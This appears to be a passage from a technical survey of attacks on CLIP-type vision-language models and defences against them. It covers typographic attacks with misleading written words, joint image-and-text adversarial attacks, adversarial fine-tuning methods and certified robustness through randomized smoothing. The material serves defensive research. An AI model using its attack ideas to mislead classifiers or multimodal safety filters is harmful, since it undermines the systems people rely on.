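This is an image attack because the word reaches the model as pixels and moves the image vector towards the taxi prompt. The class prompts are unchanged, so Δw is zero, and training the text encoder to resist misspellings does not protect against the attack.

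Robust image encoders, however, are trained against small changes to pixel values. A handwritten word visibly changes a small part of the picture, by far more than 2/255, so this training doesn't limit Δv for such a picture.

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photographs of objects next to sticky notes with unrelated words on them. They made clean versions for comparison by covering the writing with the note's colour. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word. The accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 99.14% on the clean versions to 40.14% with the writing visible, so it chose the word more often than the object. The 99 CLIP-type models in the study lost 26 percentage points on average.

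Some of the errors in other tests of this kind could occur because the added text hides part of the object. To check this, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, wrote a random wrong class name on every ImageNet validation image and tested both CLIP and conventional classifiers on the results. The accuracy of a conventional ViT-B/32 fell only from 78.73% to 75.03%, while that of CLIP with the same architecture fell from 63.40% to 45.06%. CLIP predicted the written class for 13.07% of the images, and the conventional model did so for 0.02%. The conventional model was trained on labels alone, so nothing in its training connected the letters of a word with its meaning.

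Wang and colleagues also replaced CLIP's prompts with automatically optimised ones, but accuracy on the pictures with writing rose by only two points, to 47.01%. Changes inside the image encoder help more. *Dyslexify* (2025) traces the effect of written words to attention heads in the second half of the encoder's layers, which pass information about the words to the final image vector. Switching these heads off improved accuracy by up to 22.06% on a version of ImageNet-100 with added words, and lowered it by less than 1% on the ordinary version. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports gains in object accuracy for all five CLIP models tested, again with a loss of less than 1% in ordinary accuracy.

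Training CLIP to resist pixel attacks may make it worse at classifying images that contain misleading words. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested six robust CLIP models, four trained with the method of Schlarmann and colleagues and two with TeCoA. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 pictures with misleading words, robust CLIP scored 31.6%, lower than standard CLIP. The researchers did not attack the class prompts. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced the answer were smoother for robust CLIP, but the written words still affected them.

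The training target that Schlarmann and colleagues use may explain why their method doesn't help here. They train the new encoder to give an attacked image the same vector that the original CLIP gave the clean image. If the original CLIP already places the image of the clock with its note close to "taxi", an encoder that reproduces its vectors perfectly will make the same mistake.

That explains a lack of improvement but not a decline. The likely cause seems to be a general loss of accuracy on difficult pictures, because Jia and colleagues found that robust CLIP also did worse than standard CLIP on ImageNet-A, scoring 34.17%. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an older type of network misclassified, with no misleading words added. The result on RTA-100 therefore doesn't prove that robust training makes CLIP more sensitive to writing in images. Comparing each robust model with the model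 it was trained from, on the same pictures with and without the words, would separate the two effects.

Jia and colleagues also ran a test on "natural language-induced adversarial examples", which are image attacks despite their name. A search program looks for descriptions, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", that make an image generator produce pictures which a classifier gets wrong. The program edits the words that go into the generator, not the class prompts. Standard CLIP scored 38.25% on these pictures.

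Misleading words can also appear without an attacker. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) used an image-editing model to add words to ImageNet pictures in forms such as neon signs, billboards, engraved plates and watermarks. A street scene may contain several of these, and one of the words may be a class name.

An attacker who controls both inputs could change "taxi" to "taxxi" in the class list and write "taxxi" on the note beside the clock to match. Both changes might then raise the similarity between the picture and the wrong prompt, and the interaction term Δv · Δw might be positive. The typographic tests described here all used clean class names, so they can't show whether this would work better than an ordinary note.

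## Training both encoders to resist attack

Adversarial fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on attacked inputs. Researchers first applied it to CLIP's image encoder alone, and most newer methods still leave the text encoder unchanged. A few also train on altered text. Depending on the method, they change whole words in class names, single letters in captions, or the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens. This choice affects whether the robustness extends to class names absent from training.

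### TeCoA and FARE

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in 2022. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences, standard adversarial training destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the match between images and text. TeCoA keeps the class prompts in the training loss to prevent this. Its objective is

min[image encoder] Σᵢ max[|δ| ≤ ε] −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ + δ).

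For each training image xᵢ, PGD searches for the pixel change δ that makes the true class yᵢ least probable. The update then adjusts the image encoder so that the attacked image fits its class better. The class prompts stay clean and the text encoder stays frozen.

Schlarmann and colleagues see two weaknesses in this objective. It uses only the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so training may distort how images match any other text. It also depends only on the direction of the image vector and lets its length change arbitrarily, which harms other systems that use the raw vectors, such as language models that answer questions about pictures. Their own method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), uses no text at all:

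min[f] Σᵢ max[|δ| ≤ ε] ‖f(xᵢ + δ) − f₀(xᵢ)‖².

Here f₀ is the original image encoder and f is the one being trained. FARE needs no labels, and two passes through ImageNet take about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet with both methods and two training budgets. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on 13 other datasets. The attack is APGD at 2/255.

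| Image encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 67.0% | 43.1% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 54.2% | 42.3% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% |

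TeCoA does better on ImageNet, where the test uses the class names from training. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy is similar or higher. Both methods assume clean class prompts, and these tests attacked only the images.

### How MMCoA trains both encoders

Zhou and colleagues extended TeCoA to text with MMCoA (multimodal contrastive adversarial training). Let v be the vector of the clean image and v′ that of the attacked image, and let w(k) and w′(k) be the vectors of class prompt k before and after a text attack. The two losses are

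L(image) = −log { exp[v′ · w(y)/τ] / Σₖ exp[v′ · w(k)/τ] }

L(text) = −log { exp[v · w′(y)/τ] / Σₖ exp[v · w′(k)/τ] }

and MMCoA minimises ½ L(image) + ½ L(text). L(image) is TeCoA's loss. L(text) asks for the correct class when the image is clean and all the prompts have been edited. Training repeats these steps:

1. Ten steps of PGD change each image in the batch by at most 1/255 per pixel value, using the clean prompts.
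2. BERT-Attack replaces one token in each prompt.
3. The program computes both losses and updates both encoders.
4. The next batch gets new attacks, computed against the updated model.

Each loss pairs an attacked input with a clean partner. Zhou and colleagues argue that matching attacked images to clean images and attacked prompts to clean prompts would not keep images aligned with text, and that matching attacked images to attacked prompts would offer no useful guidance. They don't report an experiment comparing the three pairings, however, and other methods use the two they rejected with some success. FARE matches attacked images to clean ones, which works because its targets come from the original CLIP and already align with text. Dong and colleagues train on attacked images and altered prompts together.

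MMCoA never trains on an attacked image paired with attacked prompts, which is the combination a joint attack uses. Of the terms in the change in similarity, L(image) reduces Δv · w and L(text) reduces v · Δw. The interaction term Δv · Δw shrinks only as a by-product of reducing the other two.

### Accuracy under joint attack

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on four datasets and tested each model on the dataset it was trained on. They tested mainly with their separate attack. On three datasets, they also ran 100 steps of Co-Attack, a coordinated attack. All the figures below are for image classification.

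| Dataset | CLIP, separate attack | Clean fine-tuning, separate attack | TeCoA, separate attack | MMCoA, separate attack | TeCoA, Co-Attack | MMCoA, Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.65% | 64.39% | 79.53% | 84.52% | 85.58% | 87.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.42% | 7.74% | 44.34% | 55.13% | 48.13% | 60.40% |
| TinyImageNet | 2.18% | 4.10% | 19.80% | 39.19% | 17.94% | 22.88% |
| ImageNet | 1.80% | 3.47% | 11.96% | 30.02% | – | – |

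Under the separate attack, MMCoA leads TeCoA by 5 points on CIFAR-10, 11 on CIFAR-100, 19 on TinyImageNet and 18 on ImageNet. Most of the ImageNet lead comes from MMCoA's greater robustness to the text attack. Under that attack alone, MMCoA scores 41.34% and TeCoA 15.84%. Under the image attack alone, MMCoA scores 46.58% and TeCoA 41.47%.

Under Co-Attack, MMCoA's accuracy on TinyImageNet is 22.88% instead of 39.19%, and its lead over TeCoA shrinks from 19 points to 5. On the two CIFAR datasets, Co-Attack is the weaker attack. This may be because its loss pushes the image away from the matching text but not toward any particular wrong class. With 200 classes, an image that moves far enough will probably end up near some wrong prompt, but with ten classes it may not. ImageNet was not tested with Co-Attack, so a coordinated attack might lower the 30.02% accuracy there considerably.

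The separate attack also seems to leave room for a stronger one, because it does about as much damage as two unrelated attacks would. MMCoA's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 67.79%. If the two single attacks caused errors independently among the images that the model classifies correctly without an attack, accuracy under both would be 46.58% × 41.34% / 67.79%, or 28.4%. The measured accuracy is 30.02%. The same calculation comes within about two points of the measured accuracy for both TeCoA and MMCoA on all four datasets. An attacker who aimed the pixel change and the text edit at the same rival class should do better.

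MMCoA loses less clean accuracy than one might expect from adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet it stays within four points of a model fine-tuned only on clean data, and on ImageNet it scores higher (67.79% against 64.57%). Visual prompting and fine-tuning only the image encoder both gave lower accuracy under joint attack than fine-tuning both encoders. Visual prompting, which Zhou and colleagues also tried, leaves both encoders frozen and learns a pattern to add to every image. It scored 66.79% under joint attack on CIFAR-10 and 28.37% on CIFAR-100.

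### New images and new class names

Each model above was trained on the classes it was tested on, so those results don't measure zero-shot robustness. Zhou and colleagues came closer to measuring it by fine-tuning models on ImageNet and testing them on 14 other datasets as well. The averages below are for the separate joint attack and include ImageNet.

| Training images per class | TeCoA, joint attack | MMCoA, joint attack | TeCoA, clean | MMCoA, clean |
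|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 4.64% | 4.64% | 63.05% | 63.05% |
| 1 | 4.59% | 4.87% | 62.67% | 62.75% |
| 5 | 6.43% | 9.84% | 54.84% | 58.29% |
| 50 | 15.00% | 18.46% | 51.67% | 53.76% |
| All | 19.96% | 22.00% | 54.34% | 54.62% |

Training on all of ImageNet raises average joint accuracy from 4.64% to 22.00% and lowers clean accuracy from 63.05% to 54.62%. (CLIP's clean average is probably nearer 62.7%, since one entry seems to be miscopied.) On the datasets other than ImageNet, MMCoA averages 21.9% and TeCoA 20.5%, so training on attacked text gains only 1.4 points there. Accuracy also varies widely between datasets. MMCoA reaches 82.99% on STL-10 and 61.47% on CIFAR-10, which each have ten common classes, but only 2.49% on flowers and 1.86% on aircraft models. TeCoA does better on four of the 14 datasets, including textures, where it scores 15.05% and MMCoA scores 7.71%.

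Almost none of the improvement over CLIP comes from resistance to text attacks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no method significantly improved robustness to text attack under large shifts between training and test data, among which they count new class names. During training with 50 images per class, average accuracy under text attack fell at first and then levelled off, much like clean accuracy. Accuracy under text attack rose on only a few datasets, notably ImageNet, Caltech101 and TinyImageNet. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, so few if any of its class names are new.

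A likely reason is that the training contains very little text. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images but only 1,000 class names. With ten candidate replacements for one token in each name, an epoch draws on about 10,000 attacked prompts. The ImageNet test uses new images but the same class names, and BERT-Attack may well produce the same replacements as in training. MMCoA's 41.34% on ImageNet under text attack therefore partly reflects performance on text used in training.

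Replacing whole words makes this worse. If BERT-Attack changes "bullfrog" to "lizard", L(text) trains the model to match "lizard" with photographs of bullfrogs. This helps when the same replacement comes up again, but it teaches the model nothing about edits to the names of aircraft or flowers, and it gives "lizard" a wrong meaning. Training on misspellings would at least teach the encoder something true, such as that "bullfrg" means bullfrog. Zhou and colleagues themselves suggest that clean text may be better for training when the class names at test time are very different.

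### LEAF

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained text encoders on captions with single-character edits. Their method, LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), uses FARE's objective for text:

min[g] Σᵢ max[t′] ‖g(t′) − g₀(tᵢ)‖².

Here g₀ is the original text encoder, g is the encoder being trained, and t′ is any text within k character edits of the caption tᵢ. In the final version, k is 1 and no edit may create a new English word. The training text is 80,000 captions from DataComp, a collection of image captions from the web.

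The maximum over t′ has to be computed for every batch, and Charmer is too slow for that. The number of texts it tries depends on a caption's length, which also makes it hard to process many captions at once. LEAF uses a simpler search with a fixed number of trials, ρ:

1. It picks ρ random positions in the caption, puts a space in each one in turn and keeps the position with the highest loss.
2. It tries ρ random characters in that position and keeps the one with the highest loss.

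With 128 captions per batch and ρ = 50, each step runs the text encoder once on 6,400 sentences. For the small ViT-B/32 model, LEAF takes 3.2 seconds to attack a batch, while the fastest version of Charmer takes 15 seconds and the more thorough version takes 118. Over the 30 epochs of LEAF's training, the attacks would take about 17 hours, 3 days and 26 days respectively. The faster search reduces robustness only slightly. After one epoch, the model trained with LEAF scored 59.8% on AG-News under Charmer's attack, and the models trained with Charmer scored 60.2%.

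With ρ = 1, the program makes one random edit without searching. Training with these edits raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 on attacked news items by 9.9 points, compared with 18.7 points at ρ = 50. Anyone who lacks the resources for adversarial training could therefore get about half of the benefit by training on random misspellings.

The rule against new words matters for image classification. Without it, training at ρ = 50 lowered clean ImageNet accuracy to 65.5%, from 74.7% with the FARE image encoder and the original text encoder. The final model, trained with the rule, scores 72.6%. Accuracy probably fell without the rule because an edit from "cat" to "car" trains the encoder to give "car" the vector of "cat", and ImageNet contains many pairs of similar words that the classifier has to distinguish.

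LEAF's robustness extends to text unlike its training captions. On the news items in AG-News, the model does better than standard CLIP with up to five edits, although training used only one. In the search test on MS-COCO, the model with two robust encoders ranked the right photograph first for 48.7% of clean queries, 45.1% with one edit and 40.2% with two, compared with 30.7% for standard CLIP with two edits. These results are better evidence of transfer than MMCoA's, but the two methods differ in training text, type of edit and loss, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

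Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test LEAF on edited class names, although trying every one-letter misspelling of a short class list would take little compute.

### Training on a hierarchy of class names

Dong and colleagues address a different limitation of TeCoA and FARE, which usually train on ImageNet, where classes have specific names such as "kit fox". They argue that the robustness learned this way does not extend to superclasses, broader categories such as "canine" and "carnivore". Under AutoAttack at 1/255, TeCoA scores 47.20% on superclasses, and their method scores 57.13%.

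These figures support a weaker claim. Under attack, TeCoA keeps 76% of its clean accuracy on superclasses and 71% on the original classes. About three quarters of the ten-point gap between the methods under attack comes from the difference in clean accuracy, which is 61.80% for TeCoA and 71.68% for the newer method. TeCoA's robustness does seem to extend from "fox" to "carnivore", but it classifies superclasses less accurately than the newer method even without an attack.

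Their method trains on several levels of the class hierarchy at once. For ImageNet, the hierarchy comes from WordNet and has up to five levels of superclass above each class. The method represents each category with a text prompt. No single photograph shows "canine" in general, so the method averages image vectors from the relevant classes instead. It places all vectors in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which the available room grows rapidly towards the edge. General categories sit near the centre and specific ones near the edge, like a tree that branches outwards.

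The attack during training takes three PGD steps and changes the image and the prompts together. It maximises a weighted sum of the classification losses at all levels, with the most specific level weighted highest. Each pixel value may change by up to 1/255, and each coordinate of the token embeddings by up to 0.0002. The appendix specifies that the embedding shift applies to the context around the class name, such as "This is a photo of a", so the name's embedding stays clean. Training updates the whole image encoder but only the last layer of the text encoder. That layer is a linear map, so it can dampen certain directions for all texts at once but can't change how the earlier layers process a misspelling.

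Dong and colleagues then tested several methods with real text edits, which makes theirs one of the few papers with joint attacks on classification. BERT-Attack and GBDA, which uses gradients to choose replacement words, change only the text, while Co-Attack and SGA change both the text and the image. The figures are average accuracies, presumably over the 15 classification datasets in their main experiments.

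| Training | Clean | BERT-Attack | GBDA | Co-Attack | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.62% | 36.22% | 34.97% | 25.87% | 25.14% |
| FARE | 59.67% | 35.76% | 35.08% | 25.10% | 24.87% |
| Hierarchical, attacked images only | 61.27% | 40.53% | 40.28% | 30.85% | 30.19% |
| Hierarchical, attacked images and prompts | 62.14% | 41.78% | 41.55% | 31.76% | 31.13% |

The full method has the highest accuracy under every attack, about six points above TeCoA's under Co-Attack and SGA. Training on altered prompts contributes only about one of those points, and it raises clean accuracy by nearly as much. Under BERT-Attack, the full method keeps 67% of its clean accuracy and TeCoA keeps 69%. The text encoder has hardly become more robust, which fits the fact that training used small shifts and clean class names. The larger gain comes from better classification in general.

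The table is also hard to compare with other work. It has no row for undefended CLIP, although Zhou and colleagues found that TeCoA was no better than CLIP under text attack on average, and Dong and colleagues don't appear to state how many words the text attacks could replace. Their 31.76% therefore can't be ranked against MMCoA's 22.00%.

### Better text for training the image encoder

Other recent methods make better use of text in training but still defend only the image encoder. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, replace class names with captions. They found that CLIP can still recognise much of a picture's other content after an image attack against its class label. The attack lowered the average similarity between image and label from 0.285 to 0.120, but lowered the similarity between image and full caption only from 0.313 to 0.203. Training on such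 attacks may therefore protect only the features that matter for the label.

QT-AFT uses a vision-language model to write a caption of about 50 words for every ImageNet training image. Its loss combines FARE's distance from the original vector with a contrastive loss that matches each attacked image to its own caption among the others in the batch. With CLIP ViT-B/16 and AutoAttack at 4/255, QT-AFT averaged 25.8% robust accuracy over 16 datasets, compared with 22.4% for FARE and 21.8% for TeCoA. Replacing the captions with class names in the same loss gave 23.3%. On the larger ViT-L/14, QT-AFT had higher clean accuracy than FARE (57.2% against 54.5%) but slightly lower robust accuracy (24.7% against 25.5%), a deficit due to a single medical dataset with two classes.

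Waseda and colleagues also removed parts of the captions to see which words matter. With only the nouns left, robust accuracy was 25.6%, almost the same as with full captions. Without nouns it fell to 23.2%, but on a dataset of textures, whose class names are mostly adjectives, it rose from 14.6% to 20.8%. The best training text thus seems to depend on the kind of class names the model will later be used with.

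Cui and colleagues use the text encoder in another way. Their method, TRAG, works out how each ImageNet class prompt's vector would respond to small changes in its token embeddings. It treats the directions of the strongest responses as directions in which meaning tends to vary. During training, it penalises the shift Δv of an image vector from its original position by

Δvᵀ M Δv,

where the matrix M gives more weight to those directions, especially for class names that fit the image. If M weighted all directions equally, this would be FARE's penalty applied to vectors of length one. TRAG adds the penalty to TeCoA's loss.

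Cui and colleagues derive M by limiting Δv · Δw, the interaction term of a joint attack, for small prompt shifts Δw. In principle, this makes it harder for a pixel change and a small prompt change to reinforce each other. But the text encoder is frozen, so the method doesn't reduce v · Δw, the damage a text edit does on its own. The small shifts also don't cover spelling errors.

On CLIP ViT-B/32 with an image attack at 2/255, TRAG averages 35.09% over 16 datasets, compared with 29.86% for QT-AFT, 29.34% for FARE and 26.33% for TeCoA. Most of TRAG's lead over FARE comes from combining TeCoA's loss with a penalty like FARE's, rather than from weighting directions with the matrix M. When Cui and colleagues weighted all directions equally and left everything else unchanged, the model still scored 34.44%.

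Cui and colleagues attacked text only in their retrieval test, which used Flickr30K. Each model's score was the average of two figures, the share of photographs for which a correct caption ranked first and the share for which one ranked in the top ten. TRAG scored 54.20% under BERT-Attack, which changes only the text, 35.40% under the separate attack and 61.80% under Co-Attack. All eight models scored higher under Co-Attack than under BERT-Attack, which would not happen if Co-Attack were a strong joint attack. The separate attack is therefore more informative here, and TRAG scored nine points higher than TeCoA and two points higher than FARE under it.

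| Method | Text in training | Encoder it changes | Edited text in published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Clean class prompts | Image | Class prompts (Zhou and colleagues, Dong and colleagues) |
| FARE | None | Image | Class prompts (Dong and colleagues) |
| MMCoA | Class prompts, clean and with one token replaced | Both | Class prompts |
| LEAF | Captions with one character edited | Text | News items, search queries, captions for image generation |
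| Hierarchical method | Class and superclass prompts with shifted context embeddings | Image, and the last layer of the text encoder | Class prompts |
| QT-AFT | Clean captions | Image | Captions in retrieval (Cui and colleagues) |
| TRAG | Clean class names | Image | Captions in retrieval |

### Defences that act at test time

Some defences leave both encoders unchanged and correct each image when it arrives. The counterattack of Xing and colleagues and the CSR method of Nie and colleagues both do this, and both assume that the class prompts are clean.

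Under a joint attack, a test-time image correction can normally do no better than restore the clean image vector. The classifier then compares a clean image with edited prompts, so its accuracy is the same as under a text attack alone. Zhou and colleagues measured this accuracy at 13.65% for undefended CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet. With MMCoA it would be 41.34%, so a test-time defence can help more if the text encoder is robust too.

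Cui and colleagues mention a second kind of test-time defence, which tunes the prompt for each image without changing the pixels. If the tuning changes only the vectors for the context around the class name, a name edited by the attacker stays in the prompt. The tuning also starts from the attacker's wording.

If the operator writes the class list, a program can compare it with an approved copy before computing the prompt vectors. This is much simpler than training the text encoder to resist attack, and it is practical because the list is short and rarely changes. Images can't be checked this way because they have no approved copy. The check also doesn't help when users or suppliers provide the class names, which is where a robust text encoder would be most useful.

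## Proving that no joint attack within a budget succeeds

A model may classify an image correctly under every attack tested and still fail under an untested one. A certificate proves that no attack within a stated budget changes the model's answer for that image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate. It gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, while testing with attacks gives an upper limit.

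*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. No new attack within the budget can break a valid certificate, but the methods that scale to large networks are conservative and may fail to certify an image even when no such attack could change its predicted class. A wide gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can therefore mean that the attack was weak, the proof was loose, or both.

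### Randomized smoothing for images

Randomized smoothing replaces a single classification with a vote:

1. It makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to each. The noise on every pixel value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. It classifies every copy and returns the class with the most votes.
3. From the votes, it computes a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class.
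4. If p is above one half, no pixel change δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R can alter the result of the vote, where R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the ℓ2 size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof works because the noisy copies of an image and those of a slightly altered image overlap heavily, so a small alteration can change only a limited share of the votes. In the worst case, the winning class's probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below R. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone can't guarantee a larger radius. The proof holds for any network but covers only the vote, so the guarantee requires deploying the vote, with many runs of the image encoder per decision.

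Suppose σ = 0.25 and the classifier labels 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph "cat". Cohen and colleagues accept a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023). With that setting, p is about 0.897 and R is 0.25 × 1.265, or 0.316.

This radius is small compared with the budgets in most attacks on CLIP. Changing all 150,528 values of an image by 1/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1.52. With σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of 0.95. With σ = 0.5, p must be at least 99.88% to cover the whole 1/255 budget.

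More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 with a classifier that was 67% accurate without an attack. At radius 2, they certified 19% with a classifier that was 57% accurate without an attack. Both classifiers were conventional networks trained on noisy images.

### Certificates for zero-shot CLIP

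Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, applied the method to zero-shot CLIP. The image vectors don't depend on the class names, so the researchers stored the vectors of all 100,000 noisy copies of each image and reused them whenever the prompts changed. For an early CLIP model, this cut the time to certify an ImageNet image with new prompts from 67 seconds to 1.44 seconds. The stored vectors take up 204.8 MB per image, and the certificate is exactly the same.

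Each certificate holds for one fixed list of prompts. Nirala and colleagues found that two templates could produce very different vote shares for the same image even when their prompt vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.98. A certificate for the clean prompts therefore doesn't apply to a slightly edited list.

CLIP also handles noise badly because its training images were clean. Nirala and colleagues found that certified accuracy dropped considerably as the noise level σ grew, even though they added the noise after CLIP's preprocessing, where the same pixel change counts as a larger distance. When they measured the certified radius in the original pixels, they could certify very little.

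A denoiser can help certify more images without retraining CLIP. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) placed one in front of CLIP ViT-L/14's frozen image encoder and a small correction network behind it. At σ = 0.5, the share of images certified at radius 0.5 rose from 37.0% to 72.6%. This test covered only 50 ImageNet classes, and its class vectors came from labelled images instead of prompts.

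Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, certify CLIP-type models against shifts of the image vector in a direction defined by a pair of sentences, such as towards "triangular" for a photograph of gyoza. They calculate where along that direction the predicted class changes. Their result doesn't bound how far an attacker can move the vector by altering pixels, and they keep the class prompts fixed.

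### Why text needs another treatment

Text edits are discrete, so text has no direct analogue of Gaussian noise. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes choosing a suitable noise distribution for prompts as an open problem.

Certificates exist for text classifiers. *CERT-ED* (2024) derives a certificate for a smoothed classifier, covering every text within a given edit distance of the input. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* limits how much one edit can change the classifier's scores without adding noise, so the answer cannot change if the top class leads by enough. The method divides each layer's output by the largest factor by which that layer can magnify a change, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. On AG-News, the method certified 38.80% of news items against one edit and 13.93% against two.

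That method works only for convolutional networks, but CLIP's text encoder is a transformer. Both methods also protect the text the model classifies. Random edits would do more harm to a short class name than to a long news item.

### Checking every edit

Short class names allow a simpler proof, because the exact text step uses a table of every edited prompt to find M(v), the lowest margin for an image vector v. If M(v) is above zero, no text attack within the budget succeeds on that image. This certificate is exact and requires no sampling, but it holds only if the pixels are unchanged.

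A joint certificate must also cover the pixel changes. No published study appears to provide one for editable class names. The two constructions below are derived from published theorems, and nobody seems to have tested them.

One option is to combine the table of edits with a bound on the shift of the image vector. Xia and colleagues average the vectors of the noisy copies instead of counting votes. For every pixel change of ℓ2 size up to r, they guarantee that the averaged vector has a cosine similarity to the clean vector v of at least

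c = 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1,

where S is ½(1 + the mean similarity between the noisy copies and the clean image), and Φ⁻¹(S) must exceed r/σ. With fixed texts, class y stays ahead of class j if

v · [w(y) − w(j)] / ‖w(y) − w(j)‖ > √(1 − c²).

The left side is the distance from v to the boundary between the two classes. To also cover text edits, the tester would check this inequality for every permitted version of the true prompt against every permitted version of each rival. For the ten CIFAR-10 classes, this means about 100 million pairs per image, which a computer can handle. This check uses the vectors of actual misspellings, unlike the general bound on the loss of margin.

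CLIP's small margins make the condition very hard to meet. In the earlier cat photograph example, the margin was 0.03 and the two prompt vectors were 0.45 apart, so the certified similarity c would have to exceed 0.997 even with clean prompts. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.25, Xia and colleagues could guarantee a similarity above 0.5 for only 63.0% of images, even with the denoiser.

They also certified retrieval on MS-COCO with fixed captions. CLIP's top-ranked caption was correct for 56.1% of the clean images, and they certified 10.8% at radius 0.25. Even 10.8% seems high for such small margins. At radius 0.5, they report 9.3% for retrieval, but in their test on ImageNet images they couldn't guarantee a similarity of 0.5 for any CLIP vector at that radius.

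A stricter vote avoids the need for such high similarity:

1. The image encoder turns each noisy copy into a vector vᵢ.
2. The program uses the table of edited prompts to compute M(vᵢ).
3. A copy counts as a vote for the true class only if M(vᵢ) is above zero, meaning that this class wins under every permitted list.
4. If q, the lower bound on the probability of such a vote, is above one half, the certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(q).

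For any edited list, the true class gets at least as many votes as in this strict count. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues therefore gives the same radius for every list, and the certificate holds regardless of the order in which the attacker chooses the pixels and the edits. It covers separate and coordinated attacks, as well as a single edited list shared by all photographs.

Suppose 90% of the noisy copies are classified correctly with the clean prompts, but only 75% are classified correctly under every permitted edit. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.25, including the text attack reduces the radius from 0.316 to about 0.165.

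For ten classes, the text check takes about 1.8 trillion multiplications per image, which a graphics card can do in around a second. Encoding the noisy images takes longer. Nirala and colleagues needed 35 seconds for 100,000 copies with CLIP ViT-B/32. The main difficulty is probably accuracy, since most noisy copies must still be classified correctly under the worst misspelling. A denoiser should help, as should a text encoder trained on misspellings, such as LEAF's.

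### Hybrid randomized smoothing

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies an image and a text together by adding noise to both. The image gets normal noise with standard deviation σ. Each text token that the noise may affect is swapped for a random token with probability β. The two kinds of noise are independent, so the probability of a noisy pair is the product of the probabilities of its text and its image.

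The certificate starts from p, the probability that the classifier gives the answer of interest on a noisy pair. It then considers every possible classifier with the same p and finds the lowest probability that any of them could have after the attack. Let P(z) be the probability of noisy text z when the original text is clean, P′(z) its probability when the text is attacked, and γ(z) = P′(z)/P(z). For an image change of size r, the calculation is

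p = Σ_z P(z) · Φ(u(z)), with u(z) = r/(2σ) + (σ/r) · log[t/γ(z)],

guaranteed probability = Σ_z P′(z) · Φ(u(z) − r/σ).

The first equation determines t, which the second uses. The program repeats this for the permitted text edits and takes the lowest result. The answer is certified if that result is above the classifier's decision threshold. When the text is unchanged, γ(z) equals 1 and the formula becomes the one for images alone.

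Delattre and colleagues show that separate image and text certificates don't together guarantee robustness to a joint attack. Each certificate holds only when the other input is clean, so an attack on both inputs can stay within both limits and still change the predicted class.

Their joint image-text experiment uses a multimodal safety classifier, which labels a picture and a text together as safe or unsafe, rather than a zero-shot classifier. The averages below cover 100 examples for which at least one method gave a useful certificate. The text budget is the number of tokens added at the end.

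| Smoothing | Mean certified image radius | Mean certified text budget |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Hybrid | 3.76 (with one added token) | 3.07 |

In this test, the hybrid method performs nearly as well on each input as smoothing that input alone. But when the attacker may replace existing tokens, the mean text budget it certifies is only 0.33, compared with 1.02 for text-only smoothing. Large budgets on both inputs are also hard to certify together. At σ = 0.5, the method certified 38% of examples against three added tokens and an image radius of 0.5, and almost none against five or more tokens.

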